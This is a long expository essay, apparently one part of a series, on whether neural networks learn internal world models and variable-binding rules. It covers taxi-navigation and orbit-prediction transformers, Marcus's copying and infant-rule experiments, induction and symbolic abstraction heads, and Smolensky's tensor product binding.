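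For a more practical test, the researchers forced detours by replacing some of the network's moves with the legal move it gave the lowest probability. A perfect map would score 1 on the first three measures in the table and 100% on the last two.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal routes, 10% of moves forced | Legal routes, 75% of moves forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
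| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

The random-walk network was much more robust than the others. But Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 of its routes, adding a false street only when a route couldn't be drawn without one. The map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east and streets that would have to pass over others. They argue that occasional errors can't explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to Manhattan's. They concluded that even this network was very far from recovering the street map.

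### Marcus's ant and the map inside the network

Marcus wrote in 2025 that generative AI lacks robust world models. He defined a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of some set of entities. His example is an ant that keeps updating its estimate of its own position as it wanders, so it can walk straight home. He thinks the ant stores its position in a variable, in the algebraic sense. A taxi network that implies impossible streets looks like a clear case of a system without such a model.

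Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. They averaged the activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction in activation space per intersection. On new rides, these directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

They then tested whether the network uses these directions by replacing the taxi's current intersection with another one next to the destination, leaving everything else unchanged. In 93% of 200 such scenes, the network chose the move that leads to the destination from the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The network had also learned where the streets lead. For 77% of streets, inserting an intersection and then feeding the network a move increased the activation of the correct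 next intersection more than that of any of the other 4,515.

The network tracks its position somewhat as the ant does. When the researchers erased its record of earlier positions, the accuracy with which they could read its current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they erased its record of earlier moves instead, accuracy was still 99.0%. The network evidently works out where it is from where it has just been, without retracing the whole route. A separate component, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, favours moves towards the destination. Without it, 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the network reached only 23% of the most distant destinations, down from 94%.

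The illegal moves come largely from interference between the 4,516 directions, which overlap because most of their variation fits into 244 dimensions. If the signal for the true intersection weakens, a different intersection can become more active, and the network then chooses a move that would be legal there. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. The failures mostly happen after at least 60 moves, when the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Training almost never put the network in this situation, which made up 0.1% of positions on ordinary rides. In a test like the one behind the reconstructed map, it made up 5.4% of positions but accounted for 57% of the illegal moves.

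Reinforcing the correct position after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The compression score is still well short of 1, so either this repair is incomplete or the network has another fault.

This is the best answer to Marcus so far, because it shows that a network's outputs can imply an impossible map even when the network contains a nearly correct one, so bad outputs alone don't establish his conclusion. But it is only a partial answer, since he asked for a *robust* model, and the network's representation of its current position fails on long rides. The networks trained on shortest routes also fit his description better. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections in these networks with at least 90% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 probe had correctly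 identified the current position in them more than 90% of the time, but this average can hide many poorly represented intersections.

The ant's method also has the advantage of working on any ground, whereas the random-walk network learned each Manhattan intersection separately and would presumably fail in another city.

Critics still make the same inference about large language models from their bad outputs. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) is a blog post about ChessBench, a test of how well these models play chess. Its summary, written by Claude, attributes the models' illegal moves to a failure to keep track of the board. That may be right, but a model could also make illegal moves because it represents the board internally and uses that representation incorrectly. Only tests of the model's internals, like those on the taxi network, could distinguish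 these explanations.

### From predicting orbits to predicting forces

Kepler accurately predicted planetary orbits by describing them as ellipses, without knowing the law of force that Newton later used to explain them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's explanation.

They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. To find out what else it had learned, they designed an *inductive bias probe*, which measures how a network generalises from a few examples by training it further on many small invented tasks. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read the network's activations.

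Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and can step left, step right or stay. The researcher invents a task by giving each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trains the network on some labelled walks. A network that represents the walker's position should then give the same answer for any two walks that end in the same place. These are made-up answers from a network after four such tasks:

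| Walk | Final position | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| right, stay, stay | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, right, stay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probe produces two scores:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x_i) = \hat{m}_D(x_j) \,\big|\, \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x_i) = \hat{m}_D(x_j) \,\big|\, \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big)$$

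Here $\phi(x)$ is the true state after input $x$, and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ is the network's answer after training on the small dataset $D$. R-IB measures how often the network gives the same answer for inputs that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures how often it gives different answers for inputs that lead to different states. In the example, the two walks that end at position 2 get the same answer in three of four tasks, so R-IB is 0.75. When each of them is compared with the third walk, the answers differ in five of eight cases, so D-IB is 0.625. Over many tasks, a perfect learner would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because the random labels of two different states match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect.

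For orbits, where states and answers are continuous, the network was compared with an oracle that generalises directly from the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

They also trained the network further to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law is

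$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which doesn't even contain the distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to an oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's law all five times, so the search itself was not at fault.

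The oracle had an easier task because it received the masses. An orbit gives almost no information about a planet's mass, because light and heavy planets follow nearly the same path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues made up for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data, but the network still had to combine them with an estimate of the distance.

A smaller experiment with three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also produced mostly poor results. The prompt included ten force values among 450 positions but did not label them as forces. All three models are now more than a year old.

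The Othello results are a reason not to rely on the probe alone. Training on games barely changed the transformer's R-IB (0.71 before, 0.70 after) and lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62. But the same training raised its accuracy from 75% to 96% when it had to learn which player had more discs on the board. It had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe's scores did not reflect. Across architectures, though, networks with better scores tended to do better on such tasks.

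Vafa and colleagues also suggest that the Othello networks generalise from the set of legal moves rather than the full board. When further-trained networks predicted a wrong board, that board often allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The taxi network similarly groups intersections by their legal moves. Training a network to predict the next move puts strong pressure on it to learn which moves are legal, and weaker pressure to separate states that allow the same moves.

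### Ellipses from long memory, forces from short

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the transformer had lacked three simple inductive biases, and they trained new networks with them.

The first bias is spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own vector with random starting values, so neighbouring bins began as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from the trained vectors. The probe accounted for only 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The network needs the planet's precise position to compute the force precisely.

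In small experiments with sine waves, the unexplained share followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52 \, D^{-1.15} \, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Twice as many bins therefore need about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The simplest remedy is to feed the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes the spatial map part of the input.

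This makes the predictions unstable. When the network uses its own predictions as input, small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With suitable noise, networks that used continuous coordinates predicted more accurately than the best networks that used bins, whatever the amount of training data.

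But these networks still represented ellipses better than forces. Linear probes accounted for about 99.8% of the variation in the size and shape of the ellipse, and about 90% of the variation in the force. The result reversed when Liu and colleagues added the third bias, temporal locality, by reducing the number of past positions available to the network from 100 to 2. The probes then accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the force but only about 90% of that in the ellipse.

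The reason is visible in the equation of motion. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_i - \vec{r}_{i-1} - GM \frac{\vec{r}_i}{\lVert \vec{r}_i \rVert^3} \, \Delta t^2$$

where $\vec{r}_i$ is the planet's current position relative to the sun, $G$ the gravitational constant and $M$ the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. All that the network still has to work out is the last term, the acceleration due to gravity. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse instead.

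The two-position network might therefore have had few alternatives. Its task was also easier than the one in the 2025 study, because Liu and colleagues gave the sun the same mass in every system, while Vafa and colleagues had let the star's mass vary tenfold. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star pulls it, so a network in the original setting would need at least three. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes, so it remains unknown whether the network uses the force. They speculate that a network with a force law would do better in situations unlike its training data.

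### How much physics do the added biases contain?

None of the three biases includes gravity or an inverse-square law, and earlier systems had far more built in. According to Vafa and colleagues, Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into the architecture of a 2023 network, which then recovered his law of gravity.

Liu and colleagues borrowed training with noise from image generation. It is a general technique, and no advocate of learning would object to it. Continuous coordinates are closer to what the critics wanted. Spatiotemporal contiguity was on Marcus's 2018 list, and a network that receives positions as numbers doesn't have to discover which places are near each other. But the bins that the coordinates replaced were also a designer's choice, and an unhelpful one. LeCun had already accepted a bias towards nearby pixels in convolutional networks, though only as a necessary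 evil.

The limit of two positions is harder to classify. A preference for the recent past applies to much of nature, but Liu and colleagues chose two specifically because Newton's equation determines the next position from the last two, which is knowledge of physics. A designer who didn't know the equation would have had to try several lengths and recognise the right one. Prediction accuracy would have been a poor guide, since the networks with longer memories predicted better.

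This is a problem for Sutton's advice to build in only general methods and let learning find the rest. If prediction accuracy is the only goal, a longer memory works better, and the network learns ellipses. The ellipse can still count as a world model under a definition quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, which requires a representation to preserve causal structure only as far as the agent's tasks need it. Predicting an undisturbed orbit doesn't require representing forces. Training at scale can thus produce a structure that suits the task but isn't the one a physicist expects.

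Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, tried a bias that contains no domain-specific knowledge. They observe that attention lets a transformer look up any earlier token, so it has little need to keep a compact summary of its situation, as a recurrent network must. In the 2025 study's test with a walker on a line of five positions, an LSTM scored 0.78 on R-IB and 0.92 on D-IB, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. Teoh and colleagues left the transformer's architecture unchanged and added a term to the objective. During training, a small helper network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token, and the transformer learns to make its states predictable in this way. The researchers prove that if training succeeds perfectly, each state contains everything from the past that matters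 for predicting the future.

Beckmann and colleagues compared two small taxi networks trained on random walks, one with this extra objective and one without. A probe could predict the next intersection for 94.8% of legal moves with the objective and 81.9% without it. The compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.56. The routes in the training data had a much larger effect. Two large networks with the same architecture and objective scored 89.2% on the street test after training on random walks and 12.2% after training on near-shortest routes, although the random walks also supplied almost three times as much data.

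## Induction heads and rules that hold for any symbol

Neither Othello-GPT nor the taxi network seems to have learned a rule with a variable, one that would apply to any square or intersection without further learning. In the 1990s Marcus devised a simple test for such rules.

### Copying even numbers

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained a small network to copy binary numbers. It had one input unit and one output unit for each of the ten digits, and ten hidden units in between. When he trained it on all 1,024 possible inputs, it learned to copy them. When he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, it failed on odd numbers. Given a row of ones, it copied all of them except the last, which it turned into a zero. Changing the learning rate or the number of hidden units or layers didn't help.

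Marcus conceded that this is a reasonable generalisation, since every correct answer in training ended in 0. But the adults he tested informally on a shorter version of the problem consistently copied the final 1. In his view, people apply one operation, copying, to a variable that can hold any digit, while the network learns ten unrelated tasks.

The learning rule explains the failure. Backpropagation changes the weight from unit $a$ to output unit $j$ by

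$$\Delta w_{aj} = \eta \,(t_j - o_j)\, o_j (1 - o_j)\, x_a$$

where $x_a$ is the activation of unit $a$, $o_j$ is the output, $t_j$ is the correct output and $\eta$ is the step size. No other output unit appears in this formula, so learning to copy the first nine digits teaches the tenth output unit nothing. Its own target is always 0, and its weights change until it stays off. The tenth input unit has a similar problem. Its activation is 0 throughout training, so the weights leading out of it keep their random starting values.

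A recurrent network failed a verbal version of the test. After learning "a rose is a rose", "a tulip is a tulip" and so on, it did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Teaching the network "blicket" in other sentences, such as "the bee sniffs the blicket", did not help. Marcus argued that more of the same training would be useless too, because a network that had learned the pattern for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth.

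Marcus concluded that only a system with innate machinery for manipulating symbols can extend such rules to arbitrary items. His experiments don't establish this much, because they used small networks in which every word or digit had its own unit. He acknowledged that a different learning algorithm might succeed, though he saw no evidence of one that could do so without presupposing variables.

### Seven-month-olds and "ga ti ga"

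*Rule learning by seven-month-old infants* (Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues, 1999) looked for the same ability in infants. The infants first heard three-syllable sequences with either an ABA pattern ("ga ti ga") or an ABB pattern ("ga ti ti"). They then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Fifteen of the 16 infants preferred the pattern they had not heard before. On average they listened to it 40% longer, according to *ManyBabies 3*, a later multi-laboratory study of the effect.

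Because all the test syllables were new, the infants could not have relied on which syllables usually follow which. A second experiment removed an accidental regularity in the first experiment's consonants, and again 15 of 16 infants preferred the unfamiliar pattern. The researchers concluded that infants can extract and generalise "abstract algebraic rules".

This finding is famous, but the evidence for it is mixed. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and called the findings "diverse, messy, and occasionally contradictory". Even a reliable effect would show only that the ability appears early, not that it is built in, since a seven-month-old has already heard months of speech. The task is still a good test for networks, whatever infants can do, because a network can't solve it by remembering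 facts about particular syllables.

### How an induction head works

Language models can pick up a pattern from their input and continue it without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. The simplest known mechanism for it is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies what followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example of a text that contains "The cat sat on the mat". When "The cat" appears again, induction heads make "sat on the mat" more likely to follow.

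Suppose the input is A B … A, where A and B can be any two symbols, and let $e(A)$ and $e(B)$ be their vectors. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first is a previous-token head. At each position, its query matches the key of the position just before, so it copies the symbol there into the current position's vector. The vector at B then becomes roughly

$$h_j = e(B) + M e(A)$$

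where the matrix $M$ moves A's vector into dimensions reserved for the previous symbol. B's position now carries a mark showing that A came before it.

The induction head itself is in a later layer. At the second A, position $i$, it computes a query, which it compares with the key from every earlier position $j$:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

Training has adjusted $W_Q$ to extract the current symbol, $W_K$ to extract the mark left by the first head, and $W_V$ to extract the symbol at position $j$ itself. The query and the key at B's position therefore both contain A. Suppose this match scores 8 after scaling and the other 99 positions score 0. Since $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$, B's position receives $2{,}981 / (2{,}981 + 99)$, or about 97%, of the attention. The head's output is then almost entirely B's value, which raises the probability that the model predicts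 B.

None of these matrices refers to a particular word. They compare two symbols and move a third, so the mechanism works for any symbols whose vectors differ enough. This comes close to the copying operation that Marcus thought networks could not learn.

One ordinary attention layer isn't enough, because all the heads in a layer work from the same input vectors. In the first layer, B's vector contains only B and its position, so no key computed from it can match A. If the head matched the earlier A instead, it would copy A, because a position draws only on positions before it and A's vector therefore contains nothing about the B that follows. A designer could make one layer enough by mixing each key with the key before it, so the need for two layers results from how designers defined attention.

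Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how induction heads form in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional space during training, and found experimentally that only 3 of these dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head. The training time until it emerges grows with the square of the context length.

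### Which heads drive in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues wanted to show that induction heads matter for more than literal repetition. They found that the heads form abruptly early in training, just as the model's ability to use its context improves sharply. In small models, removing the heads after training greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, which contain many other components that could contribute, their evidence was mostly correlational.

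A later paper, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), reports an experiment that switched off every induction head in somewhat larger models while they learned artificial sequences from context. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion became much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect, so the number of heads removed does not alone explain the damage.

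But predicting an artificial sequence is close to what an induction head does by definition. In more typical in-context learning, the prompt contains a few worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and the model has to complete the next one. Other heads produce function vectors, which represent the task the examples illustrate. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the two kinds of heads are distinct but correlated, and that performance on such tasks depends mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads early in training. The mechanism Olsson and colleagues discovered may therefore be important partly as a step toward a more abstract mechanism.

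### Heads for abstract rules

An ordinary induction head can't solve the infants' task. After "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe", the current symbol, "fe", has no earlier occurrence for the head to look up. The model has to detect that the third symbol in each group repeats the first, then apply that rule to symbols that have not yet repeated.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B does this. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who built POSH-Bench.) Each prompt contained two complete groups and an unfinished third, all made of symbols chosen at random from the model's vocabulary. The model completed 95% of them correctly. The researchers found three kinds of attention heads, which they describe as three stages of a computation:

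1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the third symbol of each complete group. They look back to the earlier symbol that is identical to it and pass on mainly that symbol's place in the group. At the second "ga", the result amounts to "same as the first", which the researchers treat as the variable A.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, work at the end of the prompt. They gather the variables from the earlier groups and predict that the next one is also A.
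3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, use the predicted variable as a pointer. In the unfinished group, A points to "wo", and they fetch it.

To test the first stage, the researchers built pairs of prompts like these:

| Prompt | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe | ABA | wo |
| ti ga ga, na li li, fe wo | ABB | wo |

The third symbol of each complete group is the same in both prompts ("ga" and "li"), but it plays the role of A in the first prompt and B in the second. The researchers copied activations at those positions from the second prompt into the first. If the activations represent roles, the model should now apply ABB to "wo fe" and answer "fe". If they represent the symbols themselves, its answer should not change. An answer of "fe" couldn't have been carried over from the second prompt, because it isn't the correct answer to either prompt.

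They measured the effect as

$$s = \big(z^*_{\text{fe}} - z^*_{\text{wo}}\big) - \big(z_{\text{fe}} - z_{\text{wo}}\big)$$

where $z$ is the model's raw score for a symbol before the change and $z^*$ its score afterwards. A positive $s$ means that the change moved the model towards "fe". The heads with high values of $s$ were also necessary for the task. As the researchers switched off more and more of them, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero, whereas with control heads they had to switch off nearly all the heads in the model to get the same result.

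Across the model's heads, the scores used to identify symbolic induction heads had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the scores for ordinary induction heads, but above 0.8 with those for function-vector heads. This suggests that Yin and Steinhardt were largely studying the same heads as Yang and colleagues.

The researchers found all three stages in eight more models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They found no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads in four GPT-2 models, which also did badly on the task. This fits the idea that the task requires these heads, though the GPT-2 models were also smaller and older.

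This is better evidence for the structure claim than Othello-GPT's local rules, because one set of heads handles arbitrary symbols. But the variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of heads still contain some information about which symbols are in the prompt. The outputs also contain information that doesn't depend on the symbols, since a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB with one set of symbols was over 98% accurate with a completely different set. Yang and colleagues point out that human reasoning isn't perfectly abstract either, because people reason better about some subjects than others.

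It is also uncertain how general the mechanism is. The same three stages appeared when the models solved analogies between strings of letters and between words. For letter strings, the models used many of the same heads as for ABA and ABB, but for word analogies the overlap was small or negative. Like Othello-GPT with its trapping rule, the models seem to have learned several versions of the same strategy.

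In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel found that the circuit partly works before a model has seen enough examples to do well. With one example in the prompt, accuracy was 17%, but it rose to 88% after she inserted activations from prompts with a different number of examples. A model can therefore have a circuit for a rule and still give wrong answers, as with the taxi network's map.

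### What the designers supplied

The model learns the three kinds of heads during training, but people designed the attention mechanism, which supplies much of what a rule about sameness requires. Yang and colleagues name two features of attention that might matter. Queries and keys give the model a built-in way to measure similarity, and keeping values separate from keys lets it find an item by one property and retrieve another.

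In 1998 Marcus considered a similar proposal from a critic of his paper, who suggested solving the copying problem with a tiny network that handles one digit at a time while a control device moves it along the row. Marcus agreed that this would work, but said that the solution depended mostly on the control device and that the whole system simply implemented a program for copying each digit in turn. He could say something similar about transformers, which apply the same weights at every position and have a built-in device for moving content between positions. But an attention head learns what to look up and what to copy, whereas the critic's control device followed instructions fixed in advance.

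The dispute therefore depends on whether networks without attention can learn such rules. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. Each input contained one complete group of three symbols followed by the first two symbols of another. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads in the first layer. The transformers then applied the rule by gradually rotating the vector at the last position, without developing the other two kinds of heads, so the results mainly concern the first stage.

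Li and Webb estimated a vector for each role by averaging the activations at the third symbol, separately for ABA and ABB prompts. They then subtracted one role's vector and added the other's. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the exact answer the opposite rule requires.

They first compared transformers with different components removed, all trained on prompts that used 10,000 different symbols. The flip rate stayed at 100% when they either gave each position its own weights in the non-attention part of every layer or forced queries, keys and values to be identical. It averaged about 90% when a small learned network replaced the usual comparison of queries and keys. A plain feedforward network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

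Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms can develop without architectural inductive biases. Their result does show that rules that hold for any symbol don't depend on attention, but the plain network still had two useful features that Marcus's 1998 networks lacked.

The first is a separate slot for each position in the prompt. The network received the symbols' vectors side by side, 64 numbers per symbol. In this task the correct answer is always the symbol in slot 4 or slot 5, depending on whether the symbol in slot 3 matches slot 1 or slot 2. Marcus himself described a separate bank of units for each variable as one way to build variables into a network, like the registers of a computer. (His copying network had a unit for each digit, but a single digit's unit is a very small register, and nothing in training connected one register with another.)

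The second is a shared code. Each symbol has the same vector in every slot, and the network uses that vector again to produce its answer. Moving a vector from slot 4 to the output is then the same transformation for "ga" as for "wo", so what the network learns from one symbol can carry over to others. In Marcus's networks, each output unit had its own weights, and what the network learned about one unit didn't carry over to the rest. All of Li and Webb's networks used a shared code, so their comparison can't show whether a shared code is necessary.

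Training supplied the rule ABA and the instructions to compare symbols and copy one of them, since neither slots nor a shared code contains these. This counts against Marcus's strong claim that backpropagation can't detect relations between variables, whatever the training data, but not against the weaker claim that a learner needs some built-in way to keep items apart and represent them in a common format.

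Attention also lets a rule generalize across positions. The plain network learned a rule that works for any symbol, but only in fixed slots. If the same pattern appeared later in a longer prompt, different weights would have to handle it. An attention head applies the same matrices at every position and can find a match wherever it occurs. Most real text requires this, so a plain network's success on five symbols does not make attention unnecessary for language.

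### Which data produce the rule

The training data made a larger difference than the architecture. For each measure of variety, the table gives the flip rates of transformers for the least and most varied data, or for the point where the rate peaked.

| What varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Different training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Different symbols | 50: 0% | 500: close to 100% |
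| Different rules, with 100 symbols | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Symbols restricted to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The first row shows little about rules in particular, because networks trained on very few prompts memorised those prompts and failed on new ones. With 100 symbols and two rules, the network did well on new prompts, but swapping the roles hardly ever changed its answer as predicted. It had evidently found another solution, which Li and Webb attribute to simple statistics about individual symbols. With more symbols or more rules, these statistics become less useful, and a single comparison that works in every case becomes easier to learn.

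The table gives each network's flip rate when it first reached 95% accuracy. When Li and Webb kept training the networks with 50 or 100 symbols well past that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. Varied data may therefore affect how soon a network finds the general rule more than whether it ever does.

Ordinary language provides some of the right conditions. Li and Webb cite a 2022 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that in-context learning depends on "burstiness", the tendency of an item to recur soon after it appears, and on how often rare items occur. A novel might mention a character's surname hundreds of times in one chapter, and the name might appear nowhere else in the training data. The model can't learn much about such a name in advance, but it can benefit from looking back at how the text has used it so far.

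This puts part of the structure in the data. The designers didn't write a rule about sameness into the text, but training on millions of prompts in which sameness is the only reliable clue gives the network strong guidance. The infants in the 1999 study heard only 16 different sequences before the test. They had also heard plenty of speech in their first seven months, though probably far fewer than five million examples of ABA and ABB.

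### Does the rule extend to new symbols?

Marcus required that a rule apply to items outside the training data. Such an item can be a familiar symbol in a role it has never played, or an entirely new symbol. As an example of the first, Marcus cited an experiment in which children under 23 months heard a made-up noun only as the subject of sentences and could then use it as an object.

Li and Webb ran a comparable test by restricting symbols to a single role. In the most extreme version, half the symbols appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B, and the two halves swapped roles at test time. A network that had learned which symbols are As would give wrong answers. The transformer failed with 100 symbols, but with a larger vocabulary it did well however many symbols had been restricted. The plain network with 10,000 symbols was perfect at every level of restriction. In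 this respect the newer networks clearly go beyond Marcus's, which could not extend a function to a familiar item that had never taken part in that function.

These experiments don't test entirely new symbols, which are harder. With 10,000 symbols and five million training prompts that each use four of them, a typical symbol appears in about 2,000 prompts. The symbols in Yang and colleagues' prompts came from Llama3's own vocabulary, so usually only the combinations were new.

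The formula for the loss gives a reason to expect trouble. If $z_v$ is the network's score for symbol $v$ and $p_v$ the probability it assigns to it, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - y_v$$

where $y_v$ is 1 if $v$ is the correct next symbol and 0 otherwise. For a symbol that is never correct during training, $y_v$ is always 0, so gradient descent keeps lowering its score. The same pressure switched off the tenth output unit in Marcus's copying network. An attention head might still find the new symbol and fetch its vector, but the network would also have learned never to produce that symbol. Which effect would be stronger is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between networks.

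Commercial language models mostly avoid the problem because they split unfamiliar words into familiar fragments. A model that has never seen "blicket" can still copy it piece by piece, since it has seen all the pieces before. Marcus anticipated this kind of solution, and argued that if a network generalises only because someone chose its input code well, the ability comes from the code rather than the architecture. His point is fair, but it also applies to the infants. "Wo" and "fe" were new to them as test words, but were made up of speech sounds that a seven-month-old has probably heard many times.

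## Role and filler binding in language models

To complete "wo fe" in the infants' task, Llama3-70B has to track which symbol came first and which second. Sentences pose the same problem. To represent "cats chase dogs", a network has to store which animals do the chasing in vectors, which have no obvious place for a subject or an object. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

The simplest way to combine word vectors is to add them, but addition ignores order. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both become (4, 3). The expressions 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 would also get the same vector.

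A network could avoid this problem by using unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), by Enyan and McCoy, points out that this would require far too many vectors. With 50,000 words and 100 places in a sentence, the network would need five million. It also couldn't apply what it learned about "cats" as a subject to "cats" as an object, which makes this scheme another version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book.

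### Smolensky's tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a better scheme in 1987 and described it more fully in 1990 in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. The scheme gives each item (the filler) one vector and each place (the role) another. The tensor product of a filler and a role is a table containing every number in the first vector multiplied by every number in the second. The code for a sentence is the sum of these tables.

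Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1). "Cats chase dogs" then becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "dogs chase cats" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

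The two codes differ, and one can recover the words from them. Multiplying a table by (1, −1) cancels the object and leaves the subject. The first table gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is "cats", and the second gives (4 − 1, 3 − 2) = (3, 1), which is "dogs". Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The scheme needs only 50,100 vectors for 50,000 words and 100 roles.

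A network's activations are lists of numbers, not tables, so the general form has one more step:

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a filler, $r_i$ its role and $\otimes$ the tensor product. The matrix $W$ turns the table into a list of the right length, and $b$ is a constant. $W$ may also stretch and rotate the space, which would make the structure impossible to recognise from the numbers.

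### Replacing a network's codes with an equation

Smolensky proposed his scheme as a way to design networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and two colleagues, including Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks learn such codes on their own. In 1990 Smolensky had thought the learning methods of the time were too weak for this, but he expected that if networks ever did learn to represent language, explaining how would require his kind of analysis.

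One of their networks reverses lists of letters. Its encoder turns a list such as Q M Z into a single vector, and its decoder turns that vector into Z M Q. The researchers fitted the equation to the encoder's vectors by adjusting $W$, $b$ and the vectors for letters and places. Then they removed the encoder and gave the decoder the equation's output. If the decoder still produces the right list, the equation has captured everything the decoder needs. This is a harder test than a probe, which may extract one property and leave the rest of the vector unexplained.

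The equation can also fail, because it is very restrictive. If the roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the codes have to satisfy

$$E(\text{Q M Z}) - E(\text{Q S}) + E(\text{V S}) = E(\text{V M Z})$$

and most of the functions a network could learn do not.

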